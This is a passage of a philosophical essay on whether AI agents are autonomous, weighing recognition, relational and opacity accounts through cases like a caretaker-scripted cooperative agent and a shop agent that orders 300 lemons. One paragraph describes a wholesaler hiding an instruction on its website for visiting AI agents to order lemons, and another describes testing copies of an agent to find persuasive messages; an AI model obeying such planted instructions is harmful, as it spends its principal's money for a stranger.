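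Under the model, the parties need not be human. Two translation agents could divide a long manual between them, hold each other to deadlines and argue about who should do the captions. If each really acknowledged its own responsibilities and recognised the other's authority, the two would form the smallest community that Brandom describes, and neither would need recognition from a human. But if they were only exchanging messages that resembled those of people working together, they would lack these attitudes, and recognition from any number of customers would not supply them.

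## Can a community be wrong about which agents are autonomous?

In section 258 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. The diarist can check whether today's sensation is the same as last week's only by asking himself whether it seems the same. Wittgenstein concludes that we can't say the diarist is right, since nothing would count as being wrong. In section 202 he makes the point more generally: thinking that one is following a rule is different from following it.

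A recognition account of autonomy must also distinguish between seeming right and being right. Otherwise it will fail the separation tests, which require an account to allow for false attributions and unnoticed autonomy, and to explain what makes a mistaken party mistaken. An account that relies on the majority's judgment can explain a minority's mistake as disagreement with the majority, but it is less clear what would make a whole community mistaken.

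Some philosophers have tried to explain the difference between seeming right and being right by agreement alone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Saul Kripke reads Wittgenstein as holding that we can judge that a speaker means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with ours. Crispin Wright wrote in an early book on Wittgenstein that communal agreement determines whether an individual's usage is correct, but "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet". McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, quotes this passage and objects that agreement gives us only the idea of falling out of step with one's fellows, not the idea that things are a certain way whatever anybody says about them.

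The philosopher Paul Boghossian gives a concrete version of a similar objection in *The Rule-Following Considerations*. On a dark enough night, he would call a sufficiently horsey-looking cow a horse. So would 17,000 people just like him, because the same cow would fool them all. If the community's agreement determines what is correct, these people are not mistaken, and "horse" has meant "horse or horsey-looking cow on a dark night" all along. Boghossian allows that somebody might propose agreement as a replacement for our ordinary notion of truth rather than an analysis of it. But most of our words would still mean something very different from what we think they mean, because people share mistakes about almost everything.

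One could avoid this result by counting only some of the community's judgements, such as those its members make in good light. But Boghossian points out that this leaves no obvious reason to start from a community's judgements instead of an individual's.

### The caretaker's messages

An agent could fool a community much as the cow does. Suppose a housing cooperative with 100 members has an AI agent called Juno that runs its laundry rota and guest room. Juno makes promises, turns down bookings as unfair, and once excused a sick member from a month of garden duty. Ninety members argue with it, hold it to its promises and accept its decisions as its own. The other ten treat it as booking software. After a year, somebody discovers that the caretaker, Ivo, has written all of Juno's messages and the software only passes them on.

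Whether Juno was autonomous during that year depends on what kind of recognition makes an agent autonomous. The table shows what four versions of the account imply about Juno and about an agent that nobody has noticed, such as a backup job running on a server.

| Version | What makes an agent autonomous | Juno before the discovery | An agent nobody has noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual recognition | The community treats it as autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
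| Informed recognition | The community would treat it as autonomous if it knew all the relevant facts | Not autonomous, if the members would stop | Autonomous, if the community would recognise it |
| Warranted recognition | It merits such treatment | Not autonomous | Autonomous, if it merits recognition |
| Mutual recognition | It and others recognise each other, and it acknowledges its commitments | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

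If actual recognition is enough to make an agent autonomous, Juno governed itself for a year and stopped soon after somebody opened Ivo's laptop, although nothing about the software had changed. The ninety are then mistaken when they say "We were wrong about Juno", and the ten sceptics were mistaken all year in thinking that Juno was just booking software. It is also unclear how many members must recognise an agent. If forty of the ninety had lost faith in Juno after a mix-up with the washing machines, its autonomy would have depended on whether fifty out of 100 is enough.

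The members might try to withdraw their recognition retroactively, much as a court that annuls a marriage can declare that there never was one. But the court needs grounds, such as the husband's already having a wife. If the cooperative needs grounds too, then whether Juno was autonomous depends on those grounds rather than on actual recognition. If it needs none, the ninety could equally annul the autonomy of a human member they had come to dislike.

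Under informed recognition, the members were mistaken, because they would not have treated Juno as autonomous if they had known about Ivo. Most of them would probably agree. But this makes Juno's autonomy depend on how they would react to the news. Suppose sixty of the ninety are so fond of Juno that they would carry on as before. Juno would then count as autonomous, even though its software only passed on a person's messages.

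A defender could say that those sixty have not really taken in what they know. Boghossian's discussion of ideal conditions for judgement shows how hard it is to rule such people out. He imagines Neil, who sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and judges it to be a magpie because the Pope says so and Neil believes whatever the Pope says. Given strange enough background beliefs, almost any evidence can lead to almost any judgement. A member of the cooperative might know all about Ivo and still believe that Juno's spirit guided his typing.

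Boghossian was criticizing a theory that explains what words mean without mentioning meanings or beliefs. A theory of autonomy can be less strict and require that the observers have no false beliefs. But that includes beliefs about what autonomy requires, so the theory also needs a standard for judging those. The thirty members who would stop treating Juno as autonomous could supply part of that standard. They would say that Juno had never decided anything, which seems a good reason whether or not the other sixty accept it.

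In the warranted version, "warranted" must mean that Juno merits recognition whatever the evidence suggests, as a good joke merits laughter even from an audience that misses it. If it meant only that the members had good evidence, Juno would have been autonomous for a year, until the evidence changed, because its messages were thoughtful and nobody had any reason to suspect the caretaker.

We then need to know what makes an agent merit recognition. Someone who thinks autonomy is responsiveness to reasons can say that an agent merits recognition by responding to reasons. Someone who thinks history matters can say that the agent must also have acquired its values in the right way. Both could accept the warranted version without changing their views, and neither theory would need recognition to explain what makes an agent autonomous.

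Brandom's model of mutual recognition fits the case best. It requires an agent to acknowledge its commitments and accept the authority of those who hold it to them, so the attitudes of ninety people are not enough to make it autonomous. Juno's software met neither condition, but Ivo met both, since he kept a list of what he had promised and felt bad when he double-booked the guest room. The members were therefore exchanging promises with somebody who governs himself, though they were wrong about who it was.

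The model also depends less on other people's opinions than it may seem to. According to Brandom's *A Spirit of Trust* (2015), Hegel thought modern philosophers were one-sided in explaining authority and responsibility purely by people's attitudes. He thought the older view, that attitudes have to conform to statuses that exist independently of them, was one-sided too, and he wanted to keep what was right in both.

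An agent's own attitudes can't consist in the community's treating it as if it had them, because then the ninety could supply both sides of the relationship. The mutual version therefore needs an account of when an agent really acknowledges a commitment, and this fact about the agent exposes the mistake about Juno. An agent with the right attitudes is still not autonomous until somebody recognises it, so the account fails the test of unnoticed autonomy. A defender could require only that somebody would recognise the agent if they met, but would then have to say who this person is and how much she knows.

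### Is someone responsible because people hold her responsible?

Philosophers have had much the same argument about moral responsibility. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson tried to explain responsibility through the ways people hold one another responsible, especially what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. Normally we would say that we resent a reckless driver because she is responsible for what she did. Many readers take Strawson to reverse this order, so that she is responsible because of something about our practice of resenting people. Shoemaker, in *Response-Dependent Responsibility; or, A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Blame*, defends such a view by comparing being blameworthy with being funny. He acknowledges that most people reject this part of Strawson's essay.

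Patrick Todd raised the main objection in 2016. As Beglin's *Responsibility, Libertarians, and the “Facts as We Know Them”* explains it, the reversal could mean that people are responsible if it is appropriate to hold them responsible. Strawson's opponents could accept that. Libertarians about free will, who think responsibility requires a freedom incompatible with determinism, would add that holding someone responsible is appropriate only if she has that freedom. The reversal could instead mean that people are responsible if their community actually holds them responsible, or is disposed to. But then a community that blamed very young children for their behaviour could not be mistaken.

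The same choice arises between warranted and actual recognition. People with any view of what autonomy is can agree that an agent is autonomous when it is appropriate to recognise it as autonomous. But if actual recognition is what makes an agent autonomous, the ninety can't be wrong about whether Juno is.

Beglin's solution is to look at why people hold one another responsible as well as at what they do. He draws a comparison with a restaurant kitchen whose practices express a concern with getting food to customers efficiently. A cook who works against that concern can be criticised, and so can the kitchen's organisation if it slows everyone down. Beglin thinks our practices of blame similarly express basic human concerns, such as whether others act out of good or ill will. A community that blamed toddlers would go against the concerns behind its own practice. The cooperative presumably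 cares whether those who make it promises mean to keep them. Juno's software meant nothing by its promises, so the ninety were wrong by the standard of their own concern.

This gives a community something to be out of step with, but it relies on people everywhere having the same basic concerns. De Mesel and Heyndels, in *The Facts and Practices of Moral Responsibility*, offer a reply that would work even if they didn't. They separate two claims that the reversal might be making:

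- **Criterion thesis:** our practices determine what it takes to be responsible.
- **Obtainment thesis:** our practices also determine whether a particular person has what it takes.

De Mesel and Heyndels accept the criterion thesis but reject the obtainment thesis. For example, they argue that if everyone began to treat chairs as tables and call them "tables", no chair would become a table. The word "table" would eventually acquire a new meaning, which they write as "table*", and chairs would be tables*. Similarly, if people systematically held the severely mentally ill responsible, the ill would be responsible*, which is different from being responsible.

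In the most promising form of the reply that the standard is part of the practice, the cooperative's practice determines that an autonomous agent must, among other things, make its own decisions. The practice does not determine whether Juno made any, and Ivo's laptop shows that Juno didn't. The ninety were therefore wrong by their own standard. An unnoticed agent could meet that standard, so the reply passes all three separation tests.

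De Mesel and Heyndels observe that the criterion thesis is true even of witches. Our practices determine that a witch would have to be a woman with evil magic powers, and the world determines whether there are any, which there aren't. Our practices also determine what it takes to be a volcano in that sense, and nobody concludes that volcanoes depend on recognition. If a recognition account of autonomy claims only that our practices determine what it takes to be autonomous in the same sense, it is compatible with any other account of what makes an agent autonomous.

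The comparison with money suggests a stronger claim, that a community's practice gives authority to every agent that meets its criteria, just as the rules of a currency give value even to a lost banknote. Treating Juno as autonomous would then be a mistake like accepting a forged note. But such a rule can only give an agent a status. Lowering the age of majority, for example, can make a younger person's signature binding without giving her a reason of her own for signing.

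The starred concepts are also less reassuring than they look. De Mesel and Heyndels say that holding people responsible* would involve disappointment or sadness but not resentment, and so would suit the severely ill. But the objection was about a community that treats ill people like everyone else, which presumably includes resenting and punishing them. De Mesel and Heyndels agree that there would be reason to worry about such a world, and it is hard to explain why without saying that these people would not deserve their punishment, whatever the community meant by "responsible".

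That would be a criticism of the community's criteria, and Strawson denied that anyone could criticise the whole framework from outside. He wrote that it "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". De Mesel and Heyndels explain this with Strawson's comparison to grammar. A speaker can break the rules of English, but it is odd to ask whether those rules, as a whole, are the appropriate ones.

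*Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* describes a common interpretation of Strawson, on which nobody can support or challenge a whole practice with notions that the practice constitutes. It finds this interpretation incomplete because Strawson also accuses his opponent of a kind of contradiction. Strawson was later more willing to name conditions that a responsible person has to meet. According to De Mesel's *Taking the Straight Path. P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, Strawson came to say that the ability to do otherwise is one of them.

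### People whose autonomy society denied

The comparison with grammar is hardest to accept where a practice excludes people. For centuries, English common law generally prevented a married woman from owning property or making contracts in her own name. Suppose a brewer's wife in 1800 runs the business while her husband drinks. She sets the prices, knows which innkeepers will pay, and keeps her word. Her neighbours still think wives are unfit to run their own affairs.

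Because the law determines who can make a binding contract, the neighbours of a woman it barred from doing so were right that she couldn't make one, but they were wrong to think her unfit to. We can't explain what was wrong with that law using an account of autonomy that can't separate these two judgements.

If people are autonomous only because others actually recognize them as autonomous, a reformer who said in 1800 that wives could govern themselves was wrong. The claim would have become true only once enough people believed it, so the reformer could not truthfully have used it to persuade them.

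Informed recognition does little better, because the husband already has the information. He watches his wife run the brewery every day and still attributes its success to his own guidance. To get the right answer, we would have to require observers to be fair-minded as well as informed, and say what a fair-minded observer would notice about her.

On Brandom's model, two people are enough for a community, so the wife could gain recognition without waiting for the majority. Her sister might hold her to her promises and accept her authority in return. The neighbours could object that the sister, also a wife, has no standing to recognise anybody.

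In *A Spirit of Trust*, Brandom describes a related problem that Leibniz found in the work of Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century legal philosopher. Pufendorf held that a ruler needs just grounds, and not merely power, to impose obligations on people. Leibniz replied that explaining a ruler's entitlement to command by another command is circular. Similarly, if people could get the standing to recognise others only from those who already had it, the excluded would have no grounds for calling their exclusion unjust. Something about the two sisters must therefore entitle them to count.

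On the criterion thesis, whether the neighbours were wrong depends on what their criteria were. If they thought a person was fit to run her affairs when she understood business and kept her word, the wife met their criteria and they were mistaken by their own standard. A reformer could have shown them this without appealing to anything outside their practice. But if one of their criteria was being a man, they applied it correctly. On De Mesel and Heyndels' view, a modern critic who called the wife autonomous would be using a different concept, and so would not be contradicting them.

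Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) reports Jules Holroyd's argument that Strawson's approach is poorly suited to accommodating the standpoints of neurodivergent disabled people, because it makes responsibility depend on the practice of holding people responsible. De Mesel and Heyndels, following Todd, use "mental illness" to mean only the kinds that undermine responsibility. By that definition, the mentally ill are not responsible, but a community can still put the wrong people in the category.

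Beglin's appeal to basic concerns is more useful here, since a neurodivergent woman can act out of good or ill will as plainly as anyone else. However, he expects practices that fail to express our basic concerns to be controversial and relatively fringe. If we extend his account from responsibility to autonomy, the exclusion of wives is a counterexample, because it was ordinary law for centuries. To call it a mistake, we would have to accept that a central and widely accepted practice can conflict with the basic concerns that underlie it.

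### Two communities that disagree

Suppose a translation agent with no caretaker works for two neighbouring towns. In Aster, people let the agent sign contracts and argue with it about what it promised. In Birch, they treat it as a tool and take their complaints to the company that runs it.

If a community's actual recognition determines whether an agent is autonomous, the agent is autonomous in Aster but not in Birch, and the towns do not disagree, just as two countries do not contradict each other when only one accepts a foreign driving licence. This seems right about the agent's authority to sign contracts, but not about whether it governs itself. Someone in Aster who says that it does will think her cousin in Birch is wrong to deny it, and neither would expect the answer to depend on which town the agent is working for.

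The cousins may disagree about the facts. If people in Birch have found out that the company scripts the agent's refusals, and people in Aster haven't, then Aster may be mistaken by a standard that both towns accept. Every version except actual recognition allows for this kind of mistake, provided the scripts are relevant to whether the agent merits recognition or has attitudes of its own.

The towns may also agree on every fact but disagree about the criteria for autonomy. Perhaps Birch requires an autonomous agent to be able to give up goals that its makers trained into it, while Aster does not. De Mesel and Heyndels would say that the towns have overlapping concepts, since sameness of meaning comes in degrees. That is reasonable as long as the towns don't need to agree. But suppose a widow in Aster wants to leave the agent her savings, which are in a bank in Birch. The towns now need a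 common answer, and each will give reasons for its own criteria. If none of these reasons are better than the others, the towns can only bargain. If some are better, a whole town can be wrong about its criteria by a standard other than its own practice.

### When treatment is what matters

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel would be suspicious of looking for a fact about Juno behind its dealings with the members. They write about moral standing, meaning whether we owe an entity moral consideration, and base it on our relations with the entity rather than on properties such as sentience or reason. *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* quotes Gunkel as saying that status "does not necessarily depend on what the other is in its essence". He thinks it depends on how the other appears before us and how we decide to respond. Coeckelbergh expects people to ascribe a status to AIs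 according to the place AIs come to have in social life, language and culture.

*On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* explains how Gunkel's and Coeckelbergh's views differ. Gunkel thinks moral standing comes directly from the encounter with a robot. Coeckelbergh argues indirectly that because people are valuable in themselves, the robots they value may be valuable too.

This relational view does not transfer easily to autonomy. We owe a newborn a great deal of consideration, even though she does not govern herself. Even if our treatment of an entity determined what we owed it, we would need a further argument that our treatment also determined whether it governed itself.

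One reason for the view is that nobody can look inside another mind. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, quotes Coeckelbergh's proposal to avoid scepticism by relying on an entity's features as we experience them, instead of requiring certain knowledge of its real features. Uncertainty is a good reason to be careful about how we treat an entity, but not a reason to think the entity is as it appears. Juno appeared to make decisions for a year, and the members would describe what happened next as a discovery.

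Sætra leaves open whether the relational view is right. He argues that it is still centred on human beings, which its defenders hoped to avoid, because everything depends on how humans perceive and treat the robot. He also doubts that it is really about relations, because relational ethics for animals looks for something mutual, whereas here what happens in the robot seems not to matter. Brandom could make the same complaint about actual recognition.

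Sætra next objects that properties still matter, because how we relate to an entity depends on what it is like, or at least on what we think it is like. The survey *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* supports him. It found that laypeople's willingness to grant robots rights depended largely on the capacities they thought robots had or would have.

Sætra illustrates the problem with Paro, a robotic seal. Someone who has a rapport with one Paro might have responsibilities to that seal and none to any other. If she also has responsibilities to the others because people could form relationships with them, then her responsibilities depend on a feature that all Paros share, and the view has become a theory about properties.

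His last objection is that people form attachments to almost anything. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man befriends a volleyball, and many children are devoted to a blanket. If these relationships don't count, somebody has to decide which ones do, and by what criteria. Coeckelbergh's indirect argument can accommodate some of these attachments. Few people would find it absurd to say that burning the blanket is wrong because the child values it, but nobody would conclude from this that the blanket is autonomous.

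### Can people tell?

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, deny that a chatbot's status as an agent can depend on how people perceive or relate to it. They consider common-sense judgements of agency too coarse, vague and misleading to support careful moral judgements about AI. People already sometimes mistake an AI for a human, and companies have commercial reasons to make their products more deceptive. Chatbots may call themselves "I" and refer to a past or a body they don't have. Even users who know a chatbot's limits easily slip into thinking of it as more than software.

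When Symons and Abumusab wrote, GPT-4 could sustain a long conversation but still failed slightly altered versions of simple tests about what other people believe. They expected such obvious failures to become rarer, leaving people with fewer clues. More experience with chatbots would not necessarily help, because the products are changing too.

Experts' opinions do not settle the matter either. Jackson and Williams, two researchers on human-robot interaction, distinguish perceived from actual social agency and think the developer's point of view is better for analysing the actual kind. Symons and Abumusab, who discuss this view, agree that users' opinions can't settle whether something has actual social agency, but they point out that developers may also be surprised by the part their creations play in social life.

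Philosophers can err in the other direction. Many base their threshold for agency on the psychology of a typical adult human and conclude that no artefact is an agent. Symons and Abumusab prefer to look for separate components of agency, using three conditions (individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry) that Barandiaran and Almendros also apply to language models. An artefact can meet some of these conditions to some degree, and may meet them in conversation but nowhere else. An investigator could check whether Juno meets them without polling the cooperative. The software never changed what Ivo typed, so it was not the source of anything it seemed to do.

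Symons and Abumusab's account concerns minimal agency, which a system could have without governing itself. To show that a chatbot is a distinct individual, they start from what they call the common-sense position that people often have conversations with chatbots, and a conversation needs distinguishable participants. The ninety members would have said that they had conversations with Juno. They were right that somebody was answering them, but the answers came from Ivo.

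## Is an agent autonomous when nobody can explain what it does?

Once the members of the cooperative had found Ivo, they could explain everything that Juno had said. Most AI agents have no caretaker typing for them, and often even their developers can't say why an agent did one thing and not another. One view, the opacity account, treats this lack of explanation as a mark of autonomy. If nobody can trace an agent's conduct to its design or its instructions, the conduct seems to come from the agent itself.

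Suppose a village shop in England lets an AI agent order its stock. One Monday in early February, the agent orders 300 lemons, ten times the usual number. The shopkeeper didn't ask for them. The developer reads the log, finds the order but no reason for it, and concludes that the agent must have made up its own mind.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

In HIIG's *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), Thomas Christian Bächle, a researcher at the Berlin institute, observes that "autonomous" has become a common label for computer systems that can operate "in an unforeseeable manner". He reports that engineers use the word similarly. To them, an automatic system reacts to a threshold, an automated one follows detailed rules that people wrote in advance, and an autonomous one finds patterns in unfamiliar data and adapts to situations that nobody set out step by step. But Bächle himself thinks autonomy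 belongs to relations between people, machines and their surroundings, not to a machine by itself.

The Lovelace Test of machine creativity relies on the same idea. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that computing machines can do only what people program them to do. According to Vice, a machine passes the test if it produces something new, such as a novel or a piece of music, and its designers can't explain how their original code led to it. The result must not be a hardware fluke, and the machine must be able to produce it again. Selmer Bringsjord, one of the test's inventors, told Vice that engineers "know exactly what to expect from their system", but that is no longer true of AI models.

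*The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences* (2023) lists five reasons why designers can't foresee everything an autonomous system will do: the effects of having a body, gaps in their knowledge when they design it, human factors, emergent behaviour and tacit knowledge. The designers of a delivery robot, for example, may not know how its wheels will grip wet leaves, what teenagers will do to it, or how twenty of the robots will behave when they meet on the same pavement.

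A further reason is that, in machine learning, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). People may also be unable to tell which parts of a trained system they put there directly, which follow logically from those parts, and which are statistical patterns from the training data, according to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026). So the shop's developer is probably right that nobody wrote an instruction to buy lemons in February.

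Researchers can sometimes explain behaviour that nobody designed. For example, language models contain components called induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and the word "Mrs" turns up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" next. Induction heads formed during training without anybody designing them, and researchers can now explain how they work. Conversely, programmers may have written every line of an old payroll program that nobody at the company understands any more. Boden's suggestion that a system is more autonomous if its mechanisms arose within it is therefore distinct from the opacity account, because it concerns whether anybody designed the behaviour, not whether anybody can explain it.

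The developer's inference also ignores the possibility that someone else steered the agent. A fruit wholesaler may have hidden an instruction on its website for any visiting AI agent to order lemons by the hundred. The order would then look just as spontaneous to anyone in the shop. The less the developer can find out, the harder it is for him to tell whether the agent governs itself or a stranger controls it.

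### Opaque to whom, and when?

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) calls a system opaque to a person to the extent that she "is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations" of what it does. Grasping such an explanation means knowing what caused an outcome and how changes in the causes would have changed it. A job applicant grasps why a hiring program rejected her if she knows that better references would have got her the job. She needn't know how the program weighs references, just as someone can understand a volume control without knowing about its circuits.

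Vaassen describes three sources of opacity. A company may conceal how its system works, the person asking may lack the expertise to follow the explanation, or even experts may be unable to grasp the system in full. The same system can therefore be opaque to a customer and not to an engineer, and it can stop being opaque to the engineer when she learns more. Opacity is a relation between a system, an explainer and a time:

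Opaque(S, E, t): at time t, explainer E is not in a position to grasp why system S does what it does.

Whether a system is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it, so the opacity account must say whose ignorance makes an agent autonomous. It could require that the agent be opaque to at least one observer, to everyone now, or to every possible explainer.

If an agent is autonomous whenever someone can't explain what it does, the shopkeeper's agent is autonomous because she can't explain the lemons. But she can't explain her card reader either, and a toddler can't explain a kettle. There is always someone who can't explain a given thing, so everything would be autonomous. A defender could reply that the agent is autonomous for the shopkeeper but not for anyone who understands it. This version fails the first separation test because a puzzled person could hardly ever be wrong to call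 the agent autonomous. She could be mistaken only about her own position, for example if the answer was in a log she could have read.

Defining an agent as autonomous when nobody can currently explain what it does works better on the tests. The developer of the companion app knows why it sends a message at eight each morning, so a user who thinks the app decided to send it is mistaken. This is more than a disagreement between the two, because the developer has the explanation. The definition also allows an agent that nobody has noticed to be autonomous, provided that nobody could explain it.

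The problem is that autonomy now depends on what people understand. Suppose the payroll program is so tangled that only one engineer can follow it, and she dies. On this account, the program becomes autonomous when she dies, even though it still deducts the same tax from the same salaries.

Whether a system is opaque to every possible explainer depends on who counts as possible, not on who happens to be alive. Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, perhaps because they have too many connections for anyone to check, from systems that are opaque in principle, which no human being is in a position to understand. Their examples of systems opaque in principle include those that depend on mathematics nobody has worked out yet, and those that rewrite their own programs while running, so that nobody can be certain afterwards which code was in use. Even these obstacles might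 not be permanent, since mathematicians could make progress and engineers could record every rewrite.

Beings with unlimited memory and patience could restart the shop's agent from a saved copy, change one input at a time and see what the order depended on. If they count as possible explainers, very little software would be opaque, except where physical chance affected the result. If only beings with human brains count, an agent's autonomy depends on the limits of human memory, and the same agent would have had none if people had evolved to be somewhat cleverer.

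### When researchers find the explanation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal workings of AI models to explain what they do. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. Researchers have closed the gap for some simple behaviour. For example, given the words "When Anna and Ben left the shop, Ben gave the keys to", a language model should continue with "Anna". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how researchers broke such a task into parts. Some components of the model detect that one name occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others move the remaining name into the answer.

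The same survey describes a substantial gap between explaining such behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a small, early language model, and explaining planning or deception in the most advanced systems. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) adds that most of the successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. An agent is harder to study because each action it takes can change what it reads next.

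Still, suppose that in August a researcher explains the lemons. The agent had a record of the shop running out of lemons the previous February, just before Pancake Day, when much of Britain eats pancakes with lemon and sugar. In the researcher's tests, a copy of the agent orders 30 lemons without that record and 300 when she restores it.

| The agent is autonomous if its conduct is opaque to... | Verdict in February | Verdict after the discovery in August |
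|---|---|---|
| Someone | Autonomous | Still autonomous, since most of the shop's customers can't explain the order |
| Everyone now | Autonomous | No longer autonomous in ordering lemons |
| Any possible explainer | Not autonomous, although nobody knows this | Not autonomous, and the researcher has shown that it never was |

If an agent is autonomous whenever nobody can currently explain what it does, the researcher took away some of the agent's autonomy by experimenting on a copy, without changing the original. If she told nobody what she had found and then forgot it, the agent could regain that autonomy. GPT-2 Small would have chosen names autonomously until researchers worked out how it did so. A company could also help make its agents autonomous by ending its interpretability research.

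A defender could correctly reply that the discovery doesn't change what was true in February. But on the defender's view, if the agent placed an identical order for identical reasons the next year, it would no longer be acting autonomously. It is hard to see why a laptop the agent has never had contact with should make that difference.

This result doesn't arise if autonomy requires that nobody could possibly explain what the agent does, because researchers then discover whether it is autonomous without affecting it. But their discoveries could only count against autonomy, since an explanation would show that the agent was not autonomous, while a failure to find one might mean only that nobody had looked hard enough. This version and the version about everyone now both pass all three separation tests, so the tests can't be the only reason to reject them, and particular cases provide better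 reasons.

### Four cases

A random-number generator can base its output on the timing of radioactive decay. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines exactly when an atom will decay, so nobody could explain, even in principle, why the generator produced a seven and not a four. Yet the generator has no aims and does not correct its course, so even the strictest kind of opacity is not sufficient for autonomy. The Lovelace Test excludes lucky accidents by requiring that the machine be able to repeat its result, but that requirement is separate from whether the designers can explain the result.

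Imagine a thermostat locked in a steel box, whose maker has gone out of business and whose drawings are lost. The tenants could still learn a good deal by pointing a hairdryer at it, since Vaassen's definition requires them to know the causes, not the wiring. So suppose a builder also put the sensor in the flat next door by mistake. The heating now comes on whenever the neighbours open their windows, and the tenants say it has a mind of its own. When somebody finally opens the box, she finds an ordinary thermostat. If an ordinary thermostat doesn't govern itself, locking it in a box doesn't change that, even if nobody can open the box for years.

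A system can also be opaque without acting on anything. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service that uses an opaque system to flag possible threats. The system flags an unarmed person, but an officer checks the video, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. If the same system were part of a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, the same mistake could kill the person before anyone could intervene. The system that identifies threats is equally opaque in both cases, but only the weapon has much operational independence. Opacity is therefore not enough even for autonomy in the engineering sense.

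These three cases leave open whether an autonomous agent must be opaque to somebody. For example, Leila, a nurse, turns down a promotion because it would take her away from her elderly father. Her sister knew she would before the hospital made the offer. In List's milder example, his friends can predict that he won't order alcohol at a restaurant because he dislikes it, but the choice is still his. Others can predict both choices because they understand the reasons for them, which hardly suggests that Leila and List don't govern themselves.

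Now suppose that neuroscientists also explain Leila's choice completely, down to the individual neurons. If she still governs herself, then opacity isn't necessary for autonomy on any version of the account. Incompatibilists might deny that she does, but only because her choice had causes beyond her control. Those causes existed before anyone explained them, so incompatibilists wouldn't consider her autonomous even if the explanation were lost.

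### Keeping a strategy secret

The opacity account may have started from something true about autonomy. In *How Life is Like a Game of Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Dennett considers how to break even when playing that game for a lot of money. People are bad at being random, so he suggests copying a few hundred entries from a table of random numbers, translating them into moves and playing them in order. The player can predict all her moves because the list fixes them in advance, but she is safe as long as her opponent can't see it.

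Others can exploit an agent that they can predict too well. Suppose a wholesaler discovers that the shop's agent will accept any price up to 15% above last week's. He can raise the price by 15% every week, doubling it in five weeks. The agent is still following its own rule, but the wholesaler now decides what the shop pays.

In his Amherst lecture, Dennett discusses a remark by Sam Harris, a critic of free will, that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. Dennett agrees, but adds that loving one's strings includes protecting them from anyone who might want to pull them, which requires keeping one's thinking private. He believes that many people have inflated this sensible wish into a desire for absolute unpredictability, reasoning that if some is good, perfect unpredictability must be better. They therefore want choices that nothing determines. Dennett says of the game that only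 someone playing against God would need such choices, since a hidden list is enough against ordinary opponents.

On this view, opacity protects autonomy but is not what makes an agent autonomous. An agent needs this protection only against those who would take control of it. Leila loses nothing when her sister understands her, although she might have reason to hide her feelings about her father from a manipulative employer. The radioactive generator is completely opaque, but it has no plans that anyone could interfere with.

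AI agents are vulnerable to control because they can be copied and tested. Anyone with a copy of the shop's agent could try a thousand sales messages on it overnight and send the original whichever worked best. This would make the agent easy to control, but nobody would be controlling it until somebody sent the message. Similarly, List's friends know what he drinks, but that doesn't give them control over what he orders.

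An AI system's opacity can also reduce the autonomy of the people its decisions affect, which is Vaassen's main concern. A rejected applicant who can't find out what a hiring program responds to doesn't know whether to get better references, take another course or look for different work. Even if the program is reliable and fair, its opacity makes it harder for her to shape her life according to her plans.

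### Explaining an agent by its reasons

Human decision-makers are opaque too. Vaassen reports the argument that people rely on judges and committees without knowing how their brains work. A committee may explain that it rejected a candidate because she lacked experience, and nobody asks what happened in its members' brains. The researcher's discovery about the lemons allows the same kind of explanation: the agent expected people to want lemons for Pancake Day and aimed to have enough in the shop. On the opacity account, an agent would become less autonomous whenever somebody understood its behaviour in this way.

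A better account would call an agent autonomous when we can explain its conduct in terms of reasons, and that explanation reveals a pattern that a description of its mechanism doesn't show, even to someone who knows the mechanism.

This idea develops Dennett's intentional stance. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) describes Dennett's three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. Someone taking the physical stance traces the electricity through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. Someone taking the design stance uses their knowledge of the program and assumes it won't break down. Someone taking the intentional stance works out a good move, given the computer's information, and expects the computer to make it. Dennett calls anything that people can usefully predict in this third way an intentional system, and he sets aside whether it really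 has beliefs.

As Stich stresses, describing a system from the intentional stance reveals almost nothing about how it works inside. Dennett imagines two robots, Ruth and Sally, that behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's, while Sally produces the same responses by a different method of computation. The intentional stance treats all three alike. This is a drawback if self-governance depends on how an agent reaches its decisions, for example on whether it can examine its own motives.

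The stance is also very easy to adopt. Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer and believes that closing a switch will make it so. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks why anybody should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires when a chemical explanation would be deeper and more precise. He considers four answers:

- Chemistry can't explain some of the behaviour.
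- Beliefs and desires bring out a pattern that chemistry would miss.
- Nobody knows the chemical explanation yet.
- No justification is necessary, because people may look at things however they like.

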